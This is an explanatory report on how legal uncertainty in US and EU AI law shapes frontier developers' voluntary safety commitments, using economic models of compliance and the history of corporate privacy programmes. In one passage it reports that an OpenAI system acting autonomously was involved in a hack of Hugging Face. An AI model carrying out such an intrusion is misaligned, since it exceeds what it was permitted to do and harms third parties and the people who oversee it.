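# How legal uncertainty shapes AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

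## What is unsettled in AI law and what developers have promised

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to follow a safety practice that no law requires of it at the time. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many such commitments since 2023, including pledges signed at the White House and published policies on how they test their models for severe risks. They made most of these promises under legal uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether lawmakers will pass a law, what an existing law requires, or whether and how anyone will enforce it.

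There are decent reasons to expect legal uncertainty to lead developers to promise and do more for safety, and decent reasons to expect the opposite. Lawyers who cannot tell how much testing a court would call reasonable have grounds to recommend more of it, since falling short could be expensive. They also have grounds to recommend saying little about it, since a plaintiff can quote a published promise against the company. A developer that followed both recommendations would look evasive to the public, even though it looked careful to its own engineers.

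### Four kinds of uncertainty

Sometimes it is uncertain whether a law will pass at all. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill's two main parts. The first would have required developers to submit plans for testing for and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The second would have given developers a legal duty to take reasonable care against those harms, and the state attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose breach caused one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The veto left developers' legal duties uncertain because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note in passing, the bill may only have spelled out duties that developers already owed under ordinary law.

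A law can also be in force while what it requires is unclear. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies normally show that they comply with EU product rules by following harmonised standards, technical documents that carry a legal presumption of conformity. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the European Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which cannot give them the same presumption. Standards may still take years to arrive after a request. The Commission requested standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines and the first standard came out in October 2026.

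It is also unclear whether courts will hold developers liable when a model causes harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in 2026 that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and that it was unclear which laws would apply (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, citing Reuters). Because securities law punishes omissions, companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how worried Anthropic was, but better evidence that its lawyers could not tell which law applied.

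Finally, a promise or an agreement may create legal risk. A regulator can punish a broken safety promise as a deceptive practice, meaning a misleading statement to consumers, even if no law required the company to say anything. Developers that agree with each other on a safety limit may violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment to the annual defence bill on collaboration against AI security risks. Its text, published on the US government's document site govinfo, opens by defining "antitrust laws", which suggests the drafters expected those laws to matter to companies that work together on security.

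### Promise, policy and practice

A company's promises, policies and practice are different things, though people often confuse them. A promise is what the company tells the public it will do. A policy is what it writes down for its staff to follow, with thresholds, procedures and people in charge. Practice is what staff actually do, including when tests are running late the week before a launch.

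A frontier safety framework is a policy that also works as a promise, because the developer publishes it. A typical one names a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. For each risk, it sets the capability level at which the danger becomes serious, describes the tests for whether a model has reached that level, and lists the safeguards required at that point. Those usually include protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The framework also sets out who decides whether to release a model.

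Lawmakers have since followed the same outline. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares a draft federal bill of June 2026 with laws in California and New York and a bill that Illinois legislators had passed. All of them call for developers to publish a framework covering risk thresholds and mitigations, the security of model weights, internal governance, and decisions about deployment and internal use. Under the federal draft, developers would have to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days.

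Outsiders cannot tell from any of this whether staff follow the document. OpenAI had published a framework well before 2026, when an OpenAI system acting autonomously was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball's summary of a New York Times report based on company emails, staff had raised security concerns months earlier, and executives had pushed for faster model testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. The public learned of this because the newspaper saw the emails. Companies publish their promises and policies, but evidence of what they do in practice tends to come from leaks, lawsuits and the occasional outside audit. It therefore takes more evidence to show that legal doubt made a developer safer than to show that it made the developer say more.

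### The legal outlook, 2023 to December 2026

Most of the EU dates here come from European Parliament Research, and most of the US dates from December 2025 on come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

- July 2023, US: Seven companies sign voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- October 2023, US: President Joe Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government.
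- December 2023, EU: Negotiators agree on the AI Act, with a chapter on general-purpose models.
- July 2024, EU: The AI Act appears in the EU's Official Journal, with start dates spread over several years.
- September 2024, US: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025, US: President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 2025, US: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
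- July 2025, EU: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.
- August 2025, EU: The duties on general-purpose models start to apply, without fines for the first year.
- September 2025, US: Newsom signs SB 53, which turns the published framework into a legal duty in California.
- December 2025, US: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
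- December 2025, US: New York enacts the RAISE Act, its own law on frontier models.
- March 2026, US: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- May 2026, US: Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law based on notices.
- June 2026, US: Days after an executive order on voluntary federal model reviews, two House members propose a three-year override of state laws on model development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
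- June 2026, EU: Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)) and the Council follows (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), putting off the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.
- July 2026, US: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, seeks comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws.
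- July 2026, US: The FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, goes to committee in the House, by the record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
- August 2026, EU: Most of the AI Act's remaining rules take effect, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models.
- September 2026, US: Senate negotiators work on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
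- September 2026, US: Six companies sign a second White House pledge, which has no enforcement mechanism.
- November 2026, US: Democrats win both chambers of Congress for the term that starts in January, as Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes.

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal statute that set general safety duties for frontier developers or displaced state AI laws as a group. Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, remained possible, and the administration had pursued it without Congress. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot strike down a state statute by itself, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and on making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president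 nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law here. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's act, but no court had ruled on it when the state rewrote it. Untested legal threats may have influenced the rewrite, but Colorado's legislators had already amended the act once before.

AI legislation had stalled in Congress. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. According to Duball, Trump still opposed legislation later that month, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". If a bill has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then set the agenda, but Trump will still be able to veto bills.

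The version that comes back may differ from the old one on preemption of state law, the issue that matters most to the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The June draft would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate model *development* but spared laws on what happens after release. Future of Privacy Forum points out that a chatbot law requiring changes in training could fall into either category.

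A developer planning a year ahead faces a very wide range of possible legal outcomes. They run from the situation in December 2026, with a few state laws and a pledge, to something like the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the penalty would be up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations.

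### How a developer might respond, and how one could tell

Four responses to this sort of doubt recur in the cases that follow. A company is *hedging* when it takes more care than the law is known to require, in case a court or regulator later demands it. It is *forestalling* when it adopts a practice to make a stricter law less likely, and *norm-shaping* when it adopts one so that later law will copy it. *Withholding* means declining to make a commitment, or weakening one, because the commitment could create legal exposure. A company can hedge and withhold at the same time, because hedging is mainly about what it does and withholding about what it promises.

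The rival view is that law has little effect on developers' voluntary safety commitments. In this view, developers add safeguards after an accident or because customers and employees expect them, and drop safeguards when a competitor pulls ahead.

| Explanation | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Care rises while a duty is vague and eases once a court or regulator sets a lower bar | Care rises just as much where the company has no legal exposure |
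| Forestalling | Promises cluster while a bill is moving, the company cites them against the bill, and they fade after it dies | The company supports the bill, or keeps the promises long after the threat has gone |
| Norm-shaping | The company lobbies for a law that matches its own practice | The company fights a law that would write its own practice into statute |
| Withholding | The company softens a promise on legal grounds while its practice stays put | Promise and practice weaken together, which points to cost or competition |
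| Competition, reputation and incidents | Changes follow accidents or rivals' launches while the legal outlook stays the same | Changes follow bills, rulings and deadlines when little else has happened |

Forestalling and norm-shaping are hard to tell apart when a developer makes a promise, since both produce a public commitment ahead of a law. Lobbying records are better evidence of the motive than the promise itself. It also matters how much of the law was in doubt at the time. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the AI Pact, a scheme that invites companies to comply early with the act's main obligations. A developer that joined after the act had passed knew that the law was coming and roughly when, so it may simply have been preparing for it.

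A larger problem is that legal and non-legal pressures tend to arrive together. Duball connects the September 2026 pledge with a run of AI security incidents, especially the Hugging Face hack, which seems to support the rival view. But the same hack also led to a class action against OpenAI. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the hack also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to press for a September committee vote on the bill with new language on containing models. A developer that tightened its safeguards that autumn could have been reacting to embarrassment, the lawsuit or the bill, and the timing alone would not show which.

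Even the veto of SB 1047, one of the clearest changes in the legal outlook in these years, came in the same month that OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Nearly every other frontier developer later copied the method, so any change in their conduct after the veto could also be due to the new race to build such models.

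## What economic models predict when the legal standard is uncertain

Since the 1980s economists have modelled how firms respond to vague law, usually with railways, polluters or taxpayers in mind. Some of their models predict how much care a firm takes when it cannot tell how much a court will require, which applies to hedging. Others predict when an industry will restrain itself to stop a law from passing, which applies to forestalling. In both kinds of model, the prediction depends on exactly what is uncertain.

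### How a vague limit pulls in two directions

The standard model comes from *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the FTC's economics bureau. A firm picks a level of risk, x, where a higher x means less care. In the paper's example, the firm is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields, and x goes up if it runs more trains or spends less on spark arresters. For an AI developer, x might stand for how much testing it skips before a launch.

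When the firm takes a level of risk x, it earns a benefit B(x) and imposes expected harm L(x) on other people. As x rises, the benefit grows at a decreasing rate and the harm grows at an increasing rate. The best level of risk for society, x\*, maximizes B(x) − L(x). At that level, the firm's gain from a little more risk equals the extra harm, so B′(x\*) = L′(x\*), where the prime mark means the rate of change.

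Under a negligence rule, a party pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. In the model, a court sets a legal limit on risk. A firm at or below the limit pays nothing, and a firm above it pays for all the harm. If the firm knows the limit is x\*, it picks exactly x\*. Taking less risk would reduce its profit with no legal benefit, and taking more would make it owe the full L(x).

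Calfee and Craswell then suppose that the firm does not know where the limit is. It knows only how likely each possible limit is. F(x) is the chance that the court will put the limit below x, so it is also the chance that a firm at x will have to pay. The firm's expected profit is

B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and the rate at which this changes as the firm takes more risk is B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x). At the social optimum B′ equals L′, so the firm's marginal gain from more risk is

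[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

If the result is positive, the firm takes more risk than is best for society, which economists call undercompliance; if it is negative, the firm takes less, which they call overcompliance.

The term [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) favours less care because the firm may escape liability. A slightly riskier launch adds L′(x\*) to the expected harm, and with probability 1 − F(x\*) somebody else bears that added harm. The term F′(x\*)L(x\*) favours more care because the firm can raise its chance of escaping liability by being safer. If it cuts its risk a little, the probability that it has to pay falls at the rate F′(x\*), and when it escapes liability it avoids paying for the whole harm, L(x\*), not just the last increment.

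Calfee and Craswell show that court errors need not cancel out, even when the possible limits are spread evenly around x\*. Earlier writers had suggested that they would, as long as courts erred equally often in both directions. Calfee and Craswell also find that undercompliance is most likely when the best policy is to cut the risk almost to zero, because the expected damages at x\* are then small and there is little to gain by avoiding them. The worst AI risks may fit this case, since almost any avoidable chance of disaster is too much.

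### A worked example

Suppose B(x) = 10x − x²/2 and L(x) = x²/2. With no law, the firm would choose x = 10. The social optimum is x\* = 5, where 10 − x equals x.

If the firm thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6, then F(x) = (x − 4)/2 within that range. Its expected profit is 10x + x²/2 − x³/4, which peaks at about x = 4.38. The firm takes more care than is best because, at x\*, the incentive to take more care is 6.25 and the incentive to take less is only 2.5.

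If the limit could be anywhere from 1 to 9, the incentive to take less care is still 2.5, but the incentive to take more care falls to about 1.56, because a small increase in care now reduces the chance of liability by much less. The firm picks about 5.33, which is less care than is best.

| Where the limit may lie | Risk chosen if the firm pays for all the harm | Chance of having to pay | Expected profit | Risk chosen if the firm pays only for harm above the limit |
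|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5.00 | 0% | 37.5 | 5.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.38 | 19% | 32.4 | 5.58 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | 5.00 | 50% | 31.3 | 5.93 |
| 1 to 9 | 5.33 | 54% | 31.4 | 6.10 |

As legal uncertainty grows, the firm first takes more care, then less. When the possible limits span less than roughly 4.2 to 5.8, the firm chooses the strictest of them. As the range widens beyond that, the extra care shrinks, and it disappears when the range reaches 2.5 to 7.5. With any wider range, the firm takes too little care.

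The last column of the table uses a different damages rule, under which a firm over the limit pays only for the harm beyond what a lawful firm would have caused. A firm just over the limit owes almost nothing, so it has no large bill to avoid by being slightly safer. The term F′(x\*)L(x\*) drops out, and the marginal gain from more risk becomes [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*). This is positive whenever the firm has some chance of escaping liability, so legal uncertainty never leads to too much care under this rule.

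The case for hedging therefore depends on whether negligent firms must pay for all the harm or only the harm their negligence caused, and courts are not consistent about this. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, give the example of negligence that raises the chance of an accident from 40 to 50 percent. If the accident happens, there is only a one in five chance that the negligence caused it. In principle the firm should pay only if its negligence caused the harm, but they point to evidence that courts often award full damages when they cannot rule that out. A court would face the same difficulty if an attacker had used an AI model for a crime that might have happened anyway. If courts awarded full damages in such cases, developers would have more reason to hedge.

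Calfee and Craswell assume a firm that cares only about average profit, but they show in an appendix that managers' aversion to risk strengthens the incentive to overcomply when damages cover all the harm.

In *Probabilistic Compliance*, the tax scholar Raskolnikov (2017) objects that the comparison is of little use when nobody knows where x\* is. This is true of frontier AI, where experts disagree about how large the dangers are. He asks instead how likely a court is to find the firm's conduct lawful. In simulations, including a rerun of Calfee and Craswell's own, clearer law generally raised that likelihood. In the worked example, the firm likewise has an 81 percent chance of complying when the legal limit lies between 4 and 6, but only a 46 percent chance when it lies between 1 and 9.

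Raskolnikov also expects care to decline over time if the law stays vague. Lawyers settle on a shared reading of the standard, clients press them to approve something slightly cheaper, and the reading becomes more lenient until a regulator steps in. The argument is based on how advisers and clients behave in tax practice. Corporate privacy officers, who gained influence in the United States while privacy law was vague, may be a counterexample.

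The basic model ignores differences in what care costs firms. A clear standard leads many firms with different costs to take the same level of care. According to *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024), uncertainty makes their levels of care differ again, with lower-cost firms taking more care. Firms also judge what is "reasonable" partly by their own circumstances, so those with low costs expect a stricter standard. The later published version of *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* adds that uncertainty improves incentives for firms with unusually high or low costs but worsens them for those in the middle. If so, two AI developers could interpret the same vague duty differently, both in good faith.

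### When there may be no law, or no money to pay

These models all assume the firm knows that some legal limit exists. AI developers have often been unsure even of that, as they were while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision.

Doubt about whether a law will exist only weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that no limit will ever apply to it, and otherwise expects one between 4 and 6. Its expected damages halve, and it raises its risk level from 4.38 to about 5.16, going from too much care to slightly too little. If the chance of a law falls below about 43 percent, the firm jumps to a risk level of about 7, because it earns more by taking the risk and paying damages if it has to than by staying near the limit. The same calculation applies to a law that exists but may not be enforced.

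In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that liability matters to a firm only up to the value of its assets, so an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays however careful it was, care falls gradually as assets shrink. Under negligence, care holds up for longer and then drops sharply, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing, which makes meeting it worthwhile even for a firm that could pay only part of the damages.

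Suppose the harm in the worked example comes as a single accident of fixed size, which becomes more likely as x rises. With a known limit of 5, the firm complies as long as it can pay at least a third of the harm. If it can pay less than that, it jumps to a risk level of 7.5. If the limit lies somewhere between 4 and 6, the firm stops trying to comply once it can pay less than about 43 percent of the harm. In this example, legal uncertainty and limited assets each worsen the other's effect.

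Google could pay for the $500 million of damage that SB 1047 used as a threshold, but many start-ups could not, and a disaster with mass casualties might cost more than any developer owns. Once the damage exceeds a developer's assets, a worse disaster does not increase what the developer would have to pay. Firms in Shavell's model also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that they would never have to pay. A company may still fear a catastrophe because it could end the business and harm the people who run it, but those reasons would exist without any liability law.

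### Why firms ask for clear rules

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) find that vaguer law makes a firm worse off if regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations, which they call targeted enforcement, or if penalties grow with the size of the violation. How much a firm dislikes vague law is a separate question from how much care it takes.

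The paper's example is a cattle feedlot that must not be a "significant" polluter. Suppose the feedlot captures 60 percent of its waste, and each percentage point it falls short of the rule adds one percentage point to its chance of a penalty. If the rule requires exactly 60 percent, the feedlot faces no penalty. If the rule is equally likely to require 40 or 80 percent, the average requirement is still 60 percent, but the feedlot now has a 10 percent chance of a penalty, because half the time it falls 20 points short. The other half of the time it exceeds the requirement by 20 points, which brings it no benefit. The feedlot can change how much waste it captures, but that cannot make up for the loss the uncertainty causes.

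Without targeted enforcement or rising penalties, greater uncertainty can raise or lower profit. In the table above, expected profit rises slightly when the possible range widens from 2.5–7.5 to 1–9.

A firm may therefore prefer a clear limit that is stricter than the average of an uncertain one. The firm in the worked example expects to earn 32.4 when the limit is somewhere between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. It would earn more under any known limit looser than about 4.06. If the uncertain range is 1 to 9, it would accept a known limit as strict as 3.9.

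As evidence, Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three-quarters said yes, up from 53 percent a year earlier according to Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*. Governments were rewriting international tax rules at the time, so the rise is in the direction the theory predicts. But businesses could say yes without actually paying more tax, and Baker and Raskolnikov accept that cautious managers or a fear of bankruptcy could explain the same preference.

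They also find that a firm that maximises average profit is no worse off when the inspection rate or the size of the fine becomes less predictable, provided that the average stays the same and the variation is unrelated to the firm's own conduct. A firm can gain from vague law if it needs approval before it acts and the regulator approves only proposals that comfortably meet the standard. Vagueness then raises the chance that the regulator will adopt a very lenient reading, while a very strict reading is no worse for the firm than an ordinary refusal. AI developers might therefore want clear liability rules but tolerate vague licensing rules.

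This makes lobbying harder to interpret. A developer that supports a statute resembling its own safety policy may be trying to shape the legal standard, or it may just want to know what the rules are. It would be stronger evidence of trying to shape the standard if the developer supported one clear bill and opposed another that was equally clear but further from its own practice.

### Heading off a law with voluntary action

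In the models so far, firms take the law as given. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), they can influence whether there is a law at all. People who want stricter rules have to organise, inform themselves and lobby. If an industry restrains itself enough, a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. The model treats politics as a market the public can enter, and the industry deters entry by making the public better off, rather than by making entry less profitable as a company would with a competitor.

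The cost of campaigning for a law explains why voluntary action stops short of what the law would require. In a simplified example, a law would bring the public benefits worth 100, and campaigning for it would cost 30. If the industry offers a voluntary programme worth 70, the law would add only 30, which just covers the cost of the campaign. The public then has no reason to campaign, and the industry need not offer more. If campaigning were free, the industry would have to match the law in full, and if it cost more than 100, the industry would not need to offer anything.

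The campaign's chance of success also matters. At even odds, the public expects to gain only half of what the law would add, and a voluntary programme worth 40 is enough to stop the campaign. Below 30 percent, no programme is needed. Developers trying to forestall a law would thus promise most when a law looked likely and a campaign looked cheap, for instance after a scandal had already stirred up the public. Even then, they would act only if restraint cost them less than the law or a political fight.

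Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used US data on toxic chemical releases to test the idea that firms cut pollution voluntarily to forestall regulation. They could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in. They found that firms cut their releases more when membership was higher. This fits the theory, but members of these groups are also customers, neighbours and employees, and a company might cut its releases to please them rather than to prevent legislation. The test therefore does not fully separate forestalling regulation from concern for reputation.

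In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the theory that voluntary action reduces demand for law. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, fairly modest environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This gives an industry a reason to persuade the remaining companies to join, though each company would rather let the others bear the cost.

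Responsible Care, a chemical industry safety programme, is one of two cases that Lyon contrasts in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), in the magazine *Regulation*. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey found that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as little as the tobacco and nuclear power industries. The chemical industry's US trade association created the programme and required all its members to join, partly to head off government intervention.

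DuPont acted alone and helped bring on a stricter law. It was the world's largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and margins were low. In 1987 an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, called for production to fall by half by 1999. After new evidence of ozone damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. Governments tightened the treaty to a full phase-out in 1990. DuPont stood to gain the most from this because it was ahead in developing substitutes. Its pledge also gave regulators more reason to believe that a phase-out was affordable than lobbying alone would have.

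An AI developer whose safeguards are cheaper or more advanced than its rivals' could likewise use them to encourage a law that costs its competitors more. This norm-shaping would have a commercial motive but could still benefit the public, as Lyon thinks the CFC phase-out probably did.

Lyon gives a different origin for government-run voluntary programmes, which US agencies tend to set up when they cannot get a binding measure passed. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993, dropped it by June after opposition, and later that year released a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. The prospect of such a programme can give an industry more reason to fight the binding measure and less reason to regulate itself in the meantime. On this view, a government-brokered pledge more often indicates a weak legal threat than a strong one.

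### What the models leave out

Competition barely features in Calfee and Craswell's model, where the benefit of risk depends only on what the firm does. In a race to release AI models, a firm gains more from skipping a test when a rival is about to launch. Suppose this raises B(x) from 10x − x²/2 to 12x − x²/2 while the legal limit still lies between 4 and 6. The firm's chosen level of risk rises from 4.38 to about 4.72, although neither the law nor the uncertainty about it has changed. Part of the firm's extra benefit is the rival's loss, so society has less reason than the firm to accept more risk.

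The model also assumes that the court looks only at how much care the firm took and ignores what the firm said it would do. In practice, a published safety policy might lead a court to expect more of the company that wrote it, and perhaps of others, since courts in negligence cases may consider what an industry already does. If publication shifted the possible limits from 4–6 to 3–5, the firm would take more care, moving from 4.38 to 4, but its expected profit would fall from 32.4 to 28. A developer that foresaw this would have a good reason to keep the policy internal or word it loosely, unless customers, staff or politicians rewarded it for publishing.

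The firm in these models knows how harmful its conduct is and is unsure only about the law. Frontier developers are unsure about both, so an incident can change their view of the danger as well as the law.

With those gaps in mind, the models add several predictions to compare with the cases:

- **Vague duties:** Companies take extra care when they have a rough idea of what a duty requires and could owe large damages for just missing it.
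- **Laws that may never apply:** Care weakens as a bill stalls or enforcement looks doubtful, especially in companies that could not pay for the harm anyway.
- **Lobbying:** Companies ask for clear rules and sometimes accept stricter ones to get them, but they are less eager where they need approval before acting.
- **Forestalling:** Promises cover as much of the industry as possible but offer less than the bill would require.
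- **Norm-shaping:** A company with a lead in safety supports rules that would be costlier for its rivals.

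## Corporate privacy programmes under vague and detailed law

From the mid-1990s, US companies collected personal data online with no general privacy statute in force. Many large companies still built substantial privacy departments, which researchers later found to be stronger than those in France and Spain, where the law was far more detailed. This is probably the best-documented case of companies taking more care under a vague duty, though most of the evidence comes from interviews with the companies' own privacy staff.

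### How voluntary privacy policies became enforceable

When people began shopping and browsing online, plaintiffs tried to use older laws to challenge how companies handled personal data, and they nearly always lost. Solove and Hartzog (2014) give several examples. A court let American Express sell its cardholders' names to merchants because the sale did not deprive cardholders of any value their individual names might have had. Another court dismissed a wiretapping claim against DoubleClick, an advertising company that tracked people across websites, because the websites had consented to the tracking.

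Companies preferred to regulate themselves through "notice and choice". They posted a privacy policy that described how they used data and usually let users opt out of some of those uses. Only about 2 percent of websites had any privacy notice in 1998, but by 2001 nearly all of the most popular commercial sites had one.

Companies posted these privacy policies partly to win customers' trust and partly to forestall legislation. Solove and Hartzog cite the legal scholar Steven Hetcher, who found that the number of sites with policies jumped after the FTC threatened to recommend a privacy law. The strategy largely worked, as Congress passed statutes for a few industries but left most data collection alone, and a Clinton administration task force also recommended self-regulation.

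At first it was unclear whether a privacy policy bound the company that posted it. In 1999 the lawyer Scott Killingsworth argued that it had all the features of a contract. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government. But passengers who sued for breach of contract lost, mainly because they could not show any damage. One judge doubted that a privacy policy was a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the airline's policy.

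The FTC could act without a contract or a customer with losses, because its founding statute, as amended in 1938, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In 1998 it announced a settlement in its first internet privacy case, against the web-hosting service GeoCities, which it accused of collecting personal information deceptively. Under the FTC's test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC relied on deception in its early privacy cases and gradually added unfairness. That made the law vaguer for companies, because a practice can be unfair whatever the company's privacy policy says.

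While the FTC was enforcing only promises, a company could avoid trouble by not publishing a privacy policy. Companies therefore had the same reason to withhold promises as AI developers do. Few established companies did so, and withholding became harder over time. Congress required privacy policies from websites aimed at children in 1998 and from financial institutions in 1999, and California later required them from commercial sites that collected data on its residents. Under a 2000 agreement, US companies could receive personal data from the EU if they promised to follow certain principles and accepted FTC enforcement of that promise.

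The FTC was small but busy by the standards of this field. Solove and Hartzog count just over 170 FTC privacy complaints from 1997 to early 2014, with nine in 2002 and 24 in 2012. Its privacy division had about 45 staff. The agency could order a company to change its conduct, but it had little power to impose penalties unless the company broke an earlier order. The threat of large damages, which causes the extra care in Calfee and Craswell's model, was therefore mostly missing. If companies took extra care anyway, they must have had some other reason to respond to the vague standard.

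### What privacy officers said drove them

The management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven US companies in 1994 and found that their executives mostly ignored privacy. Some companies had no policies in important areas, and others disregarded the ones they had. Smith attributed this to ambiguous law and the lack of a regulator, and recommended uniform principles with a government board to oversee them.

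*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, published by Bamberger and Mulligan in 2011, was the first sustained study since Smith's and described a very different situation. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers, a job that had barely existed in 1994. They chose them by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates and journalists who the leaders in the field were. In *Privacy in Europe*, they explain that they wanted to learn what the companies that others copied were doing, and that the answers would not necessarily hold for companies in general. Most of the officers worked at large companies in a wide range of industries. The interviews lasted 90 to 135 minutes, and the researchers also looked at organisation charts and internal documents.

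The US officers described the law as a minimum. "The law in privacy will only get you so far," one said. The officers said they tried to work out what customers expected and to avoid using data in ways that violated those expectations, even when the law allowed it. Every US officer brought up consumer expectations in some form, and several equated privacy with trust.

They attributed this to the FTC, state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, the press and advocacy groups, and the growth of their own profession. Some had their jobs because of FTC actions against their employers. They followed the agency's reports, workshops and settlements closely, because these were the best available guide to what it might call unfair next. In Bamberger and Mulligan's account, the FTC's newer cases left companies less sure how to satisfy the law, and a well-drafted disclaimer no longer seemed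 enough. The companies were hedging against that uncertainty.

The vagueness also gave privacy officers more influence inside their companies. A chief executive can give the legal department a list of specific requirements and expect it to meet them. But if the law requires a company to respect what customers will expect of a product that does not exist yet, senior managers cannot easily tell what would comply, so they rely on a specialist who claims to know. One officer's bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means". Such officers could set their own agenda. They were part of senior management or close to it, and they spent about half their time with regulators, advocates and officers from other companies.

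They also had staff. One company employed 20 people who worked only on privacy and another 300 who handled it within their business units. A second had 30 to 40 full-time privacy employees and about 400 part-time ones. Because staff cost money, these numbers are better evidence of a company's effort than the talk of trust, but they don't show how it treated anybody's data.

Vagueness alone cannot explain the change, because the law was just as vague in 1994, when Smith blamed that vagueness for the neglect he found. The main differences by 2011 were an active regulator and the breach laws, which 45 states had passed by the time of the European study. These laws are quite specific. They require a company to tell people when it has lost control of their data, and this turned lapses that nobody would have noticed into news stories. The US record is therefore evidence for combining a vague duty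 with active enforcement and a clear disclosure rule.

Hedging is also hard to separate from concern for reputation. The FTC based its idea of unfairness largely on what consumers expect, so an officer who wanted to keep customers would have given much the same advice as one who wanted to avoid trouble with the FTC. Chief privacy officers also stood to benefit from the view that companies need to give their role more power.

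### Why German firms resembled American ones

France, Germany and Spain all applied the same EU data protection directive, each through its own statute and regulators, so comparing them holds more of the law constant. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy leads in the three countries between 2010 and 2012. The leading German companies resembled the American ones on nearly every measure, and usually went slightly further. The researchers had expected German companies to differ most from American ones, because Germany had a reputation for some of the strictest privacy law in the world.

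| Country | What regulators did | Who else put pressure on companies | How leading companies organised privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Enforced a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Advocates, the press and customers told of breaches | A senior privacy officer, with trained staff in business units |
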